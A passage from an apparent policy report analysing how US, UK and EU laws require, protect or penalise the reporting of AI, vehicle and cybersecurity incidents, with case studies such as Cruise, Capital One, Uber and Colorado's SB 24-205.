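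The Cruise case shows that a widely reported crash can still involve a hidden failure. News of the collision spread within hours, but only the company's photographs, video and data showed that the software had then wrongly registered a side impact when a woman was under the car. An objective trigger can force a company to report that a crash happened, but NHTSA still depends on the company, or on the agency's own investigators, for an honest explanation.

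### Britain's no-blame investigators

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for specialist inspectors, appointed by the transport secretary, to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. Their main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks, and the Act states that their purpose is not to establish blame or liability. Air accident investigators work on the same principle. The inspectors can demand evidence, so they don't have to rely on operators to volunteer it.

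After a crash like Cruise's, an inspector could obtain the car's data, find out why the software misread the collision, and recommend changes that other companies could use. The inspector wouldn't decide how to divide the damages between Cruise and the Nissan driver. A separate British law from 2018 requires insurers to compensate people injured in accidents caused by a car that was driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the injured person doesn't have to wait for the companies to resolve who that was.

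The Act makes it a crime for companies responsible for self-driving vehicles to give the authorities false safety information or withhold information the law requires, with heavier penalties when the offence is linked to a death or serious injury. An operator could therefore speak to an inspector whose job isn't to assign blame and still be prosecuted for leaving out information, as Cruise did in its written report.

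It is too early to know whether operators will be more open under this system. In 2025 the British government said it expected to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Operators may still be cautious with an inspector who isn't looking for blame, because insurers and injured people can use a published explanation of a crash to work out where to look for evidence.

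## What has cybersecurity learned about protecting incident reports?

A company that has been hacked faces much the same choice as a deployer whose AI system has failed. Its logs hold most of the evidence, other companies may have the same weakness, and the people it has harmed may sue. American companies have mostly responded by putting lawyers in charge of the investigation. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others, held between 2020 and 2022, to describe how this affects the findings.

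### How lawyers came to run the investigation

The first breaches that US companies had to disclose mostly involved personal data, and lawsuits were among the largest costs. Insurers therefore wanted a lawyer involved from the start. One investigator said the emergency number on many cyber insurance policies goes straight to a law firm. Involving lawyers early then spread to ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, even though these attacks lead to lawsuits less often. CrowdStrike, a security company, says outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

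The law firm usually hires the investigators under a three-way contract with the hacked company. The firm can then argue that attorney-client privilege or work-product protection covers their findings, because their work helps it give legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit. Insurers send many cases to a few specialist law firms, some of which handle thousands of incidents a year, and investigators depend on those firms for more work. One investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues that the lawyer running the response was "the most important client".

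### When a forensic report loses its protection

In 2019 a hacker stole the personal data of about 100 million customers of the American bank Capital One. The day after discovering the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which arranged for the security company Mandiant to investigate under the firm's direction. Mandiant's report covered the timeline, the controls that had failed and the repairs the bank should make. Customers sued the bank and asked for a copy of the report.

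In May 2020, a magistrate judge ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on its data breach in a class action. Litigation was already likely when Mandiant investigated, but the court concluded that Mandiant would have prepared the report in the same form without that prospect, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Capital One Ordered to Produce Forensic Report in Data Breach Class Action*. The bank had hired Mandiant in 2015 to help with any future breach, and Hutnik (2020), in *District Court Affirms Need to Turn Over Data Breach Report*, points out that the new agreement called for the same analysis as the old one. The bank had also circulated the report among technical and management staff, which suggested that it served a business purpose. A district judge upheld the order in June.

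Under this test, the most useful reports are the hardest to protect, because any sensible company would want to know how a hacker got in. One way around the test is to run two investigations. After a 2013 breach, the retailer Target had one team carry out an investigation that the payment card companies required and another investigate for Target's lawyers. Target accepted that customers could obtain the first team's work, and a court protected most of the second team's. But the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed didn't use this approach to protect privilege, mainly because of the cost.

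### What investigators stopped writing down

Many lawyers concluded from the Capital One ruling that it was safest to have no written report. None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half usually told them not to. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the ruling and at most 25% did afterward. An investigator estimated that fewer than 5% of cases had a formal report, explaining that "we would have to document all the screw ups".

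When investigators still write reports, they include less detail. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs", and a former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want a report to say that a server was vulnerable. Lawyers are especially wary of recommendations, because if investigators propose nine repairs and the company makes only three, the next plaintiff can ask why it didn't make the rest.

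Lawyers also shape the investigation. Some prefer to hire investigators who have never worked for the company, because a court is then more likely to see their work as legal work. But newcomers need time to learn the network. Substantive emails often have to go through the law firm. The employees who know the systems best may answer a question on a conference call and then have to leave before the discussion continues.

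The investigators thought the lack of written recommendations made later breaches more likely. Staff forget spoken advice or change jobs, and a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block has to be written down to be useful. Technical teams also find it harder to persuade senior managers to pay for repairs without a written recommendation. Many of the lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, but others disagreed.

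The reports that do get written are also unrepresentative. Lawyers were more willing to allow a report if the company had strong defences or if the hackers had taken no personal information. An AI incident database that relied on voluntary written reports could have the same bias, with many failures from careful hospitals and few from careless ones.

Cyber insurers almost never see the written findings of investigations they pay for. They mostly accept this because they would also pay the damages if sharing a document destroyed its legal protection, and because an insurer that demanded the findings might lose customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before they settle major AI claims. Cyber insurers' experience suggests that this will be difficult unless the reports are legally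 protected or most insurers start asking for them at the same time.

Regulators' success in getting information depended on their power over the company. Many lawyers thought it was not worth cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, because they expected it either to lack the staff to prosecute or to punish the company anyway. But a state insurance regulator that could revoke licences usually got the information it wanted.

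These interviews are good evidence of how lawyers affect an investigation, but Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or exactly what causes it. They also didn't interview companies' own general counsel, or test whether companies without written reports suffered more breaches later. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) reaches similar conclusions, but it isn't independent confirmation because the research teams overlap and the number of interviews is the same.

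The lawyers may also be exaggerating the danger. Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and few of the lawsuits reach discovery. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that specialist law firms have a commercial reason to stress privilege, because it keeps them in charge of investigations. If so, a new legal protection might not change much unless it also changed who ran the investigation.

Companies' security checks before a breach seem to have been harmed much less, although courts rarely protect the results. Lawyers do tone down the results, and one told a security firm to leave an alarming assessment in draft. But most of the people interviewed thought the benefit of preventing an attack easily outweighed the risk that a plaintiff would later read the assessment. This mildly eases the worry that liability discourages companies from looking for problems. The finding may not apply as well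 to AI, because a hacked company suffers directly, whereas a bank whose software wrongly refuses loans may hardly notice the loss.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to make it safer for companies to warn one another. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet address an attacker used, and "defensive measures" against an attack. Companies that follow its rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information, can share these with each other or the federal government and cannot be sued for doing so. The Act also gives them an antitrust exemption. When companies share information with the government, the Act preserves privilege, keeps the information out of public-records requests, and limits regulators' use of it.

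The Act doesn't protect a company from a lawsuit over the breach itself. If a hospital warns others about a malicious file that hackers used to tamper with its sepsis software, a patient injured by the tampering can't sue the hospital for sending the warning but can still sue over the injury.

Congress originally gave the Act ten years, which ran out in autumn 2025. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) reports that companies then had no protection for six weeks, until Congress restored the Act. It lapsed again at the end of January 2026, and in early February Congress renewed it until September 30. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a further extension to December 11. In early December 2026 the Act is therefore in force but due to expire again within days.

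A ten-year renewal of the Act has support from both parties and from the Trump administration's cyber officials. According to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026), the House of Representatives included one in its annual defence bill, but the Senate's version leaves it out. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants limits on government pressure over online speech in return for renewal. Part of his complaint concerns the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is separate from the Act but shares its initials, CISA.

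There is little evidence on whether companies shared less during the lapses. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat information, said he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. This is one well-placed person's impression. Figures on how much companies shared would also be hard to interpret, because the first lapse coincided with a government shutdown, and federal cuts have since reduced the number of alerts the agency sends out.

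If sharing did hold up, established members may rely more on trust and habit than on the statute. They may also have expected Congress to restore the protection, perhaps retroactively, as one Senate bill proposed. Two short lapses can't show what would happen if companies believed the protection had ended permanently.

### A duty to report, with a narrow shield

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) goes further by making reports compulsory. It applies to organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, finance and healthcare. They will have to report a substantial cyber incident to the agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. An AI system's ordinary mistake, such as a missed case of sepsis, wouldn't normally count as a substantial cyber incident.

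In return, CIRCIA gives the report three protections:

- Nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a report.
- Federal, state and local authorities generally can't use information they obtained solely through the report to regulate or penalise the company. There is an exception for regulators that let companies meet their own reporting rules by reporting to the agency.
- Opponents can't obtain the report through discovery or use it in any court or regulatory proceeding. The same goes for any record that the company created for the sole purpose of preparing, drafting or submitting it.

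(An American AI bill uses similar wording.) The last of these protections, like the one for hospitals' device reports, stops the other side from even reading the report. But CIRCIA expressly leaves all other records open to discovery. Suppose hackers shut down a power company's control system. An engineer takes notes, a team writes an analysis for management, and a compliance officer uses both to fill in the agency's form. The law protects only the form and its drafts. Customers who lost power could still seek the notes, the analysis and the system's logs, and question the engineer under oath.

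An AI law that copied this wording would likewise leave the nurse's account unprotected. It could protect less than the patient-safety privilege as Kentucky's courts apply it, because a root-cause analysis that the hospital also wanted for its own use would fail the "sole purpose" test.

Logs usually stay available even when a privilege covers the analysis. The Capital One court noted that the customers could get event logs and network diagrams, and Schwarcz and colleagues observe that this makes it harder for plaintiffs to argue that they also need a protected report. If reports are protected, then, an injured person still has evidence, but perhaps no explanation of it. An expert can work out from a server's logs how a hacker got in, but couldn't learn from the sepsis software's log why the nurse made the override.

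CIRCIA also discourages companies from staying silent. If the agency suspects that a company has failed to report, it can request information and then issue a subpoena. It may pass subpoenaed information to prosecutors or regulators, who can use it against the company. Reporting on time therefore gives a company protection that it would lose by staying silent, although a company that expects never to attract suspicion gains little from this.

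None of this binds anyone until the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency published a proposal in April 2024 and later planned to finish the rule in May 2026 (Inside Privacy, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure*). In July 2026 it expected to finish in September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), published that September, still described the rule as forthcoming, so there is no record yet of whether the protections produce franker reports.

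Schwarcz and colleagues doubt that the 2015 Act and CIRCIA will help much. They object that neither law keeps shared information out of other lawsuits. That is a fair criticism of the 2015 Act, but CIRCIA does keep out the report itself, though not the facts in it. They also object that the laws protect companies when they disclose findings but don't encourage them to write any. This objection is harder to answer, because an agency can't learn from an analysis that a lawyer told the investigator not to produce.

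They propose a privilege that would begin with the breach, whether or not a lawyer was involved, and would survive sharing with insurers, regulators and business partners. In exchange, hacked companies would have to disclose standardised information, and perhaps preserve logs and copies of disks for plaintiffs. The payment card industry already has a similar requirement in its contracts, under which a certified investigator must share the findings. The proposal should produce fuller internal reports, but injured people would have to pay experts to reconstruct from raw data what the company's investigators already knew.

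### Breach notices in Europe

The European Union has required most organisations to report breaches of personal data since May 2018, under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An organisation has 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must generally also tell the people affected. A company that processes data for another must notify the other company without undue delay. Failing to notify can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

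The GDPR doesn't stop an authority from using an organisation's breach notice to punish it for poor security, though the authority must consider how it learned of the breach, including whether the organisation reported it. In Germany, however, authorities may use a breach notice against the notifier in a criminal case or in proceedings for a fine only if the notifier consents. This rule keeps compulsory notification from conflicting with the principle that nobody should have to incriminate themselves.

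| | Must the company report? | Can a private plaintiff obtain the report? | Can authorities use it to penalise the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 Act | No | Sometimes | Generally no |
| CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect | Yes, within 72 hours | No | Generally no |
| GDPR | Yes, within 72 hours | Depends on national law | Yes, but reporting can count in its favour |
| GDPR with Germany's rule | Yes, within 72 hours | Depends on national law | Only with its consent |

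Germany's protection doesn't cover claims for damages, and a notice to customers may prompt them to sue. An employee whose mistake caused the breach arguably can't rely on the protection, because the organisation is the notifier. It also doesn't rule out a fine based on other evidence. In 2018 a German authority fined Knuddels, a chat platform, €20,000 for storing passwords unencrypted. Knuddels had reported the hack, but the stolen data had also appeared online. The authority praised the company's openness and set a low fine.

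It is hard to tell whether the German rule leads to more reports, because an earlier national law already provided similar protection, so there is no clean before-and-after comparison.

European law may also give companies a reason to document their security. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation facing a damages claim after a hack has to prove that its security measures were appropriate, which would be difficult without written records. American plaintiffs usually have to prove that the company was careless, so missing documents are more useful to the defence there.

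### The Uber concealment case

Penalties for concealment can fall on an individual as well as a company. In November 2016, hackers told Uber that they had copied its data, including information on about 57 million passengers and drivers. The FTC was already investigating Uber's security after an earlier breach, and Joe Sullivan, the company's security chief, had testified to the agency ten days before. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC or the people affected until a year later, when new management disclosed the breach and dismissed Sullivan.

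In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and taking steps to conceal it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Uber had paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with the states, and it avoided prosecution by cooperating.

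In the reporting inequality, these costs are part of F, the extra penalty for concealment, although some of the $148 million was for the breach itself. Uber's decision shows how a manager can misjudge p, the chance of having to pay after staying silent. The payment and the agreements may have made discovery look unlikely, but they also left records for the next chief executive to find and served as evidence of concealment.

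Staying silent about a breach isn't always a crime. Misprision requires a felony, in this case the hackers', and an act to conceal it. A nurse's override or a badly chosen alert threshold usually involves no felony, so the obstruction charge is the closer precedent for AI deployers. It resembles the later charge against Cruise over its crash report, and both times a federal agency was already asking questions. A deployer that nobody is investigating has much less to fear from misprision or obstruction charges.

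Personal liability could make a security chief, or a hospital's head of AI, insist on reporting incidents to the regulator. It could also lead them to pass every difficult decision to a lawyer, who may advise them not to write anything down.

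## What must deployers in the European Union report, and at what legal risk?

Deployers in the European Union don't yet have to report AI incidents under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. A deployer that identifies serious harm will have to tell both the provider and the authorities, starting in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act offers little legal protection to deployers that report, and a new law on defective products will make their reports more useful to injured people who sue.

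### Which incidents count

The duty covers "high-risk" AI systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, credit scoring or ranking emergency calls. Others are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

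The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission interprets this definition. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result and gives the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly caused any resulting harm. Breaches of fundamental rights count only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. A company would therefore have to report a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity, but probably not one applicant's unexplained rejection.

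The draft excludes incidents caused by "unexpected errors by the system-users", though it includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. This distinction could matter a great deal when a deployer and a provider share the fault. In the sepsis case, the provider could call the nurse's override an unexpected error and conclude that it has nothing to report. The hospital could answer that any provider should expect nurses to override alerts when there are too many. The provider first decides for itself whether it must report, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

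Near misses fall outside the duty to report serious incidents because they haven't led to harm, but another rule in the Act may cover some of them. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. A hospital that believes its sepsis software saves more patients than it harms will be reluctant to conclude this after one near miss. Deployers must also monitor their systems and, where relevant, pass information to the provider, so the provider could learn of near misses without a shutdown.

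### From the deployer to the authority

Suppose a private ambulance company uses software to rank emergency calls. The software gives a caller with chest pain a low priority, the ambulance arrives late, and the caller dies. Once the company has identified this as a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider under Article 26(5), and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. In its draft, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

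The provider must then file its own report with the authority in the country where the incident happened. It must do so as soon as it has established a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* also sets outer limits, which run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident:

| What happened | Latest date for the provider's report |
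|---|---|
| A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" (broadly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries) | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authority before it alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

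The authority hears from both companies, so neither can easily keep the incident quiet after the ambulance company has sent its notice. This raises p, the chance of paying after silence, for the provider. The ambulance company also loses control over how the incident is described, since the provider may report that a dispatcher ignored a prompt to ask more questions. But the process begins only when the deployer has "identified" a serious incident. If the ambulance company never compares late arrivals with the software's rankings, it may attribute the outcome to the patient's illness and a busy night rather than to the software.

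If the deployer can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead. The draft treats a provider as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours, and leaves a blank space for other examples. Under the two-day limit, a deployer that takes 24 hours to contact the provider and waits another 24 for an answer has no time left to report. The deployer may also take on the provider's duty to investigate and correct the system, although it may have no access to the model. It could at least file an incomplete report and hand over its logs.

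The sepsis software would normally be a medical device, and EU AI Act Article 73 limits reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. The provider would therefore report the patient's kidney failure under the EU's medical device rules instead. Those rules require manufacturers to report serious incidents, but mostly let each country decide whether hospitals must. Germany, for example, requires professional users to report. Article 26 of the AI Act doesn't include Article 73's limit, so once Article 26 applies, a hospital would probably still have to tell the provider about the kidney failure.

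Similar limits apply to high-risk systems in other sectors whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties. The draft gives energy, transport and finance as examples. Operators in those sectors may have to report a service failure to one authority and evidence of discrimination by the same software to another.

### What applies now

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties, until December 2, 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and until August 2, 2028 for regulated products. It did not postpone Article 73. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that were neither postponed nor already in force began to apply on August 2, 2026.

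Formally, then, providers already have a duty to report and deployers don't, but there seems to be almost nothing for providers to report. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that are on the market before those rules begin, unless the design later changes significantly. EU legislators explained that if a provider has lawfully sold one unit by then, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. A provider could argue that this exemption covers every high-risk system now in use.

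Under this exemption, the hospital may never have a duty under the Act to report the sepsis software's failures if the software is on the market before August 2028 and its design doesn't change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030, and that deadline may apply to public hospitals. A provider that wants to avoid the new duties has a reason to delay a major redesign, even one that would make the software safer.

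The guidance is also unfinished. The Act required the Commission to issue it by August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until November 7, 2025, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the expected date for a final version to apply. The Commission's page still offers only a draft. Even a final version wouldn't bind the courts, so a deployer that relied on the 24-hour rule or the exclusion for user error would take some risk.

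Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models. That duty is already in use. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the office, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A hospital or employer that only uses such a model doesn't have this duty.

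### Fines for late, false and missing reports

Article 99 sets maximum fines for several kinds of breach, including a deployer's breach of Article 26. A deployer that reports late or not at all can therefore be fined up to the maximum once its duty begins. Article 99 doesn't list Article 73, which covers reporting by providers, so national law determines the penalty for most providers that fail to report. The European Union closed this gap only for providers that the AI Office supervises, mainly those that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model.

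| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| A deployer fails to report, or reports late | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| A provider under a national authority fails to report | Depends on national law |
| A provider under the AI Office fails to report | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| A company gives an authority false, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover |

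The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to smaller ones. Since July 2026 the smaller group has included "small mid-caps", which Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover. An ambulance company in this group with a turnover of €100 million could therefore pay at most €3 million for failing to report, instead of €15 million. Each country decides whether and to what extent it will fine public bodies, so a public hospital may face no fine.

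The fine for false information applies only to replies to a request. If the ambulance company submits a misleading first report unprompted, as Cruise did after its crash in San Francisco, the authority would have to treat it as a breach of the reporting duty or use national law. The fine applies if the company then repeats the false account in reply to a follow-up question from the authority.

Reporting its own breach counts in a company's favour when an authority decides on a fine. Article 99(7) requires the authority to consider how it learned of the breach, in particular whether the company reported it. The authority must also consider the company's cooperation, its steps to reduce the harm, and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. But the Act doesn't specify how much reporting reduces a fine, so a European deployer can't predict the reduction. By contrast, an American company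 using EPA's audit policy could expect a reduction of 75% or 100% on part of its fine.

A serious incident isn't necessarily a breach of the Act. If the ambulance company used the software as instructed, supervised it properly and reported on time, it may have broken no rule. But its report could reveal a breach, for example that nobody had trained the dispatchers who were meant to oversee the software. Article 99(7) could reduce the fine for that breach, but the company would have paid no fine if nobody had found out. Unlike the EU's aviation rules, the AI Act has no provision that generally stops an authority from punishing a breach it learned about only from a report.

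### Can an injured person use the report?

Article 78 requires authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, particularly to protect trade secrets, investigations and national security. This makes it harder for a competitor or journalist to get a report from the authority, but it doesn't make the report privileged or inadmissible. The deployer and the provider still have their copies, and the Act doesn't stop a court from ordering either of them to produce one, or stop an injured person from relying on it.

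Under Article 75a(8), which the European Union added in July 2026, information that the AI Office collects "pursuant to this Article" may be used only for the purposes of the Act. On a literal reading, this apparently stronger protection does not cover incident reports, because companies send those under Article 75, while Article 75a covers the office's investigations. It would cover an answer given to an AI Office inspector but not the report that prompted the inspection. Either way, the office could still use the information to impose a fine under the Act, and most deployers would report to a national authority rather than to the AI Office.

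According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models makes clear that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a provider's lawyers, but a patient's lawyer could still use the facts in the report.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate a person injured by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. If a provider sold a hospital its sepsis software before that date, the 1985 directive applies instead, without the new rules on evidence.

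A patient who sues the provider would usually have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
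- If the provider doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the software was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use.
- If the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

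The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The AI Act's delay also weakens the presumption based on safety rules, because the Act's requirements for accuracy and human oversight won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, a patient would have to rely on other rules, such as those for medical devices.

A hospital's report could help the patient at each stage. Suppose the hospital writes to the provider that the score fell from 74 to 65 after a breathing treatment, and that two earlier patients had the same pattern. If the patient obtains this letter, it could make the claim plausible enough for a disclosure order. Without the letter, the patient may still persuade the court with other evidence, and the order could then cover the letter and any similar complaints from the forty other hospitals. Three similar failures after the same treatment are much stronger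 evidence of a defect than one patient's medical record, though they don't prove one, because even a good model misses some patients.

The directive doesn't generally make the hospital liable, since a hospital that only uses the software isn't its manufacturer. The patient could still sue the hospital for negligence under national law, which also determines how much evidence the hospital would have to disclose. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

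The hospital may have to pay even if the patient never sues it. The provider can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the hospital was partly at fault. Suppose the damages are €2 million and the hospital's raised threshold accounts for 60% of the blame. If the software was defective, the provider owes the patient the full €2 million, but may then seek €1.2 million from the hospital if national law allows it. The hospital's own letter could be the provider's best evidence for that claim. A report can therefore raise q in the reporting inequality, the chance of paying after a report.

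The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. If a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person would have to claim under another law, so reporting the failure carries less risk under this directive than reporting an injury to a patient.

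### When a deployer becomes the manufacturer

A deployer that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules define a substantial modification, the directive uses that definition. The AI Act's definition covers changes that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affect the system's compliance with the Act or change its intended purpose.

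The hospital probably didn't cross this line when it raised the threshold from 60 to 70, because the provider designed the software to let hospitals choose. It might cross it by retraining the model on its own patients, or by using a model built for adults in a children's ward. It could then owe the patient compensation even if it hadn't been careless, and would face the directive's rules on disclosure. It could escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product it hadn't modified, but this could be very hard with a retrained model, because retraining may affect every score. A hospital that keeps the modified software for its own use might also argue that it never "put it into service", and courts haven't yet settled how that term applies.

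The AI Act has a parallel rule, which starts on the same postponed dates as Article 26. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system will become its provider and take on a provider's duties, including reporting under Article 73. Under an amendment from July 2026, the original provider will then have to tell the new one about the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This should help a hospital investigate an incident. But a hospital that writes "we retrained the model in March" may be admitting that it is now both the provider and the manufacturer. Other hospitals would need to know about the retraining to judge whether their own software has the same problem.

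### Can a deployer refuse to incriminate itself?

EU law recognises a right to silence, but it protects individuals much more than companies. The leading case is *DB v Consob* (2021). Consob, Italy's financial markets regulator, fined a man known as DB €300,000 for insider dealing and another €50,000 for failing to cooperate, because he had repeatedly postponed a hearing and then refused to answer questions. The EU's Court of Justice held that regulators can't punish an individual for refusing to give answers that could establish that they committed a crime, or an administrative offence with penalties severe enough to count as criminal.

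The right covers factual answers as well as confessions, because a prosecutor can build a case from facts. It has limits even for individuals. The court said it doesn't excuse a person from attending a hearing or justify delaying tactics.

The court contrasted this with its older rule for companies, from *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case. Under that rule, a company must hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help prove it broke the law, but the authority can't force it to admit the breach. A hospital could therefore have to report that the alert fired at 7 p.m., that the nurse overrode it and that the threshold was 70, but not that it had failed in its duties under Article 26. This gives the hospital little protection, because an authority with those facts can usually draw its own conclusion.

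The nurse has more legal protection than the hospital. The AI Act places the reporting duty on the hospital, as the deployer, and the nurse could refuse to tell an investigator the reason for overriding the alert if it might lead to a prosecution for negligent injury. But a report that the nurse has already written for the hospital is an existing document, and the hospital may have to produce it.

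A doctor who works alone and uses a high-risk AI system is both an individual and a deployer. The AI Act would require the doctor to report a serious incident, perhaps including a mistake that could lead to prosecution. *DB v Consob* concerned answers to an investigator's questions but doesn't settle whether someone may refuse to file a report that the law requires before any investigation begins. Germany's consent rule for data-breach notices avoids this conflict, but the AI Act has no such rule. Even if the doctor can refuse to help a prosecutor, the right to silence doesn't prevent an injured patient from claiming damages.

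## What do United States laws and bills ask of deployers, and what do they protect?

No general United States law requires deployers to report AI incidents. Hospitals must report some failures of medical devices, and car companies must report crashes, but an employer, bank or landlord whose AI system goes wrong usually has no duty to tell any authority. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have created such a duty for one kind of failure, then repealed it before it took effect. California, New York and the main bills in Congress put the duty on developers instead. Any legal protection in those bills also goes mostly to developers.

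### Colorado's duty to report discrimination

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. If a deployer discovered that its system had caused "algorithmic discrimination", it had to notify the state attorney general without unreasonable delay and within 90 days. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as age, race or disability.

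Suppose a Denver company uses software to score job applicants, and a review shows that the software has been marking down qualified people over 50. The company would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Because the definition covered only unlawful discrimination, the notice would have been close to a confession, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could have used it as strong evidence. By contrast, a hospital can report a device failure, or a car company a crash, without conceding that anyone broke the law.

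Colorado's 2024 law did little to protect the discrimination notice. If the attorney general requested a deployer's risk-management policy, impact assessments or related records, those were exempt from public-records requests, and handing them over didn't waive any privilege. These protections didn't cover the notice. A deployer could leave trade secrets and privileged material out of it, and another exemption in Colorado's open-records law might have covered the rest, but nothing in the 2024 law kept the notice out of evidence.

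It did reward deployers that complied, in two ways. In a suit by the attorney general, the court would presume that a deployer had used reasonable care if it had met all its duties, including the duty to notify. A deployer also had a defence if it could prove that it had found and cured a violation through users' feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it had otherwise followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

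Both rewards applied only when the attorney general sued. The law created no new right for private plaintiffs, but they could still sue under older anti-discrimination laws, where neither the presumption nor the defence would help the deployer. In the reporting inequality, Colorado lowered r, the penalty on a deployer that reports, but did not lower q, its chance of paying damages after a report. If 200 rejected applicants each had a claim worth $20,000, the Denver company would have faced up to $4 million in damages even if the attorney general had given it credit for reporting.

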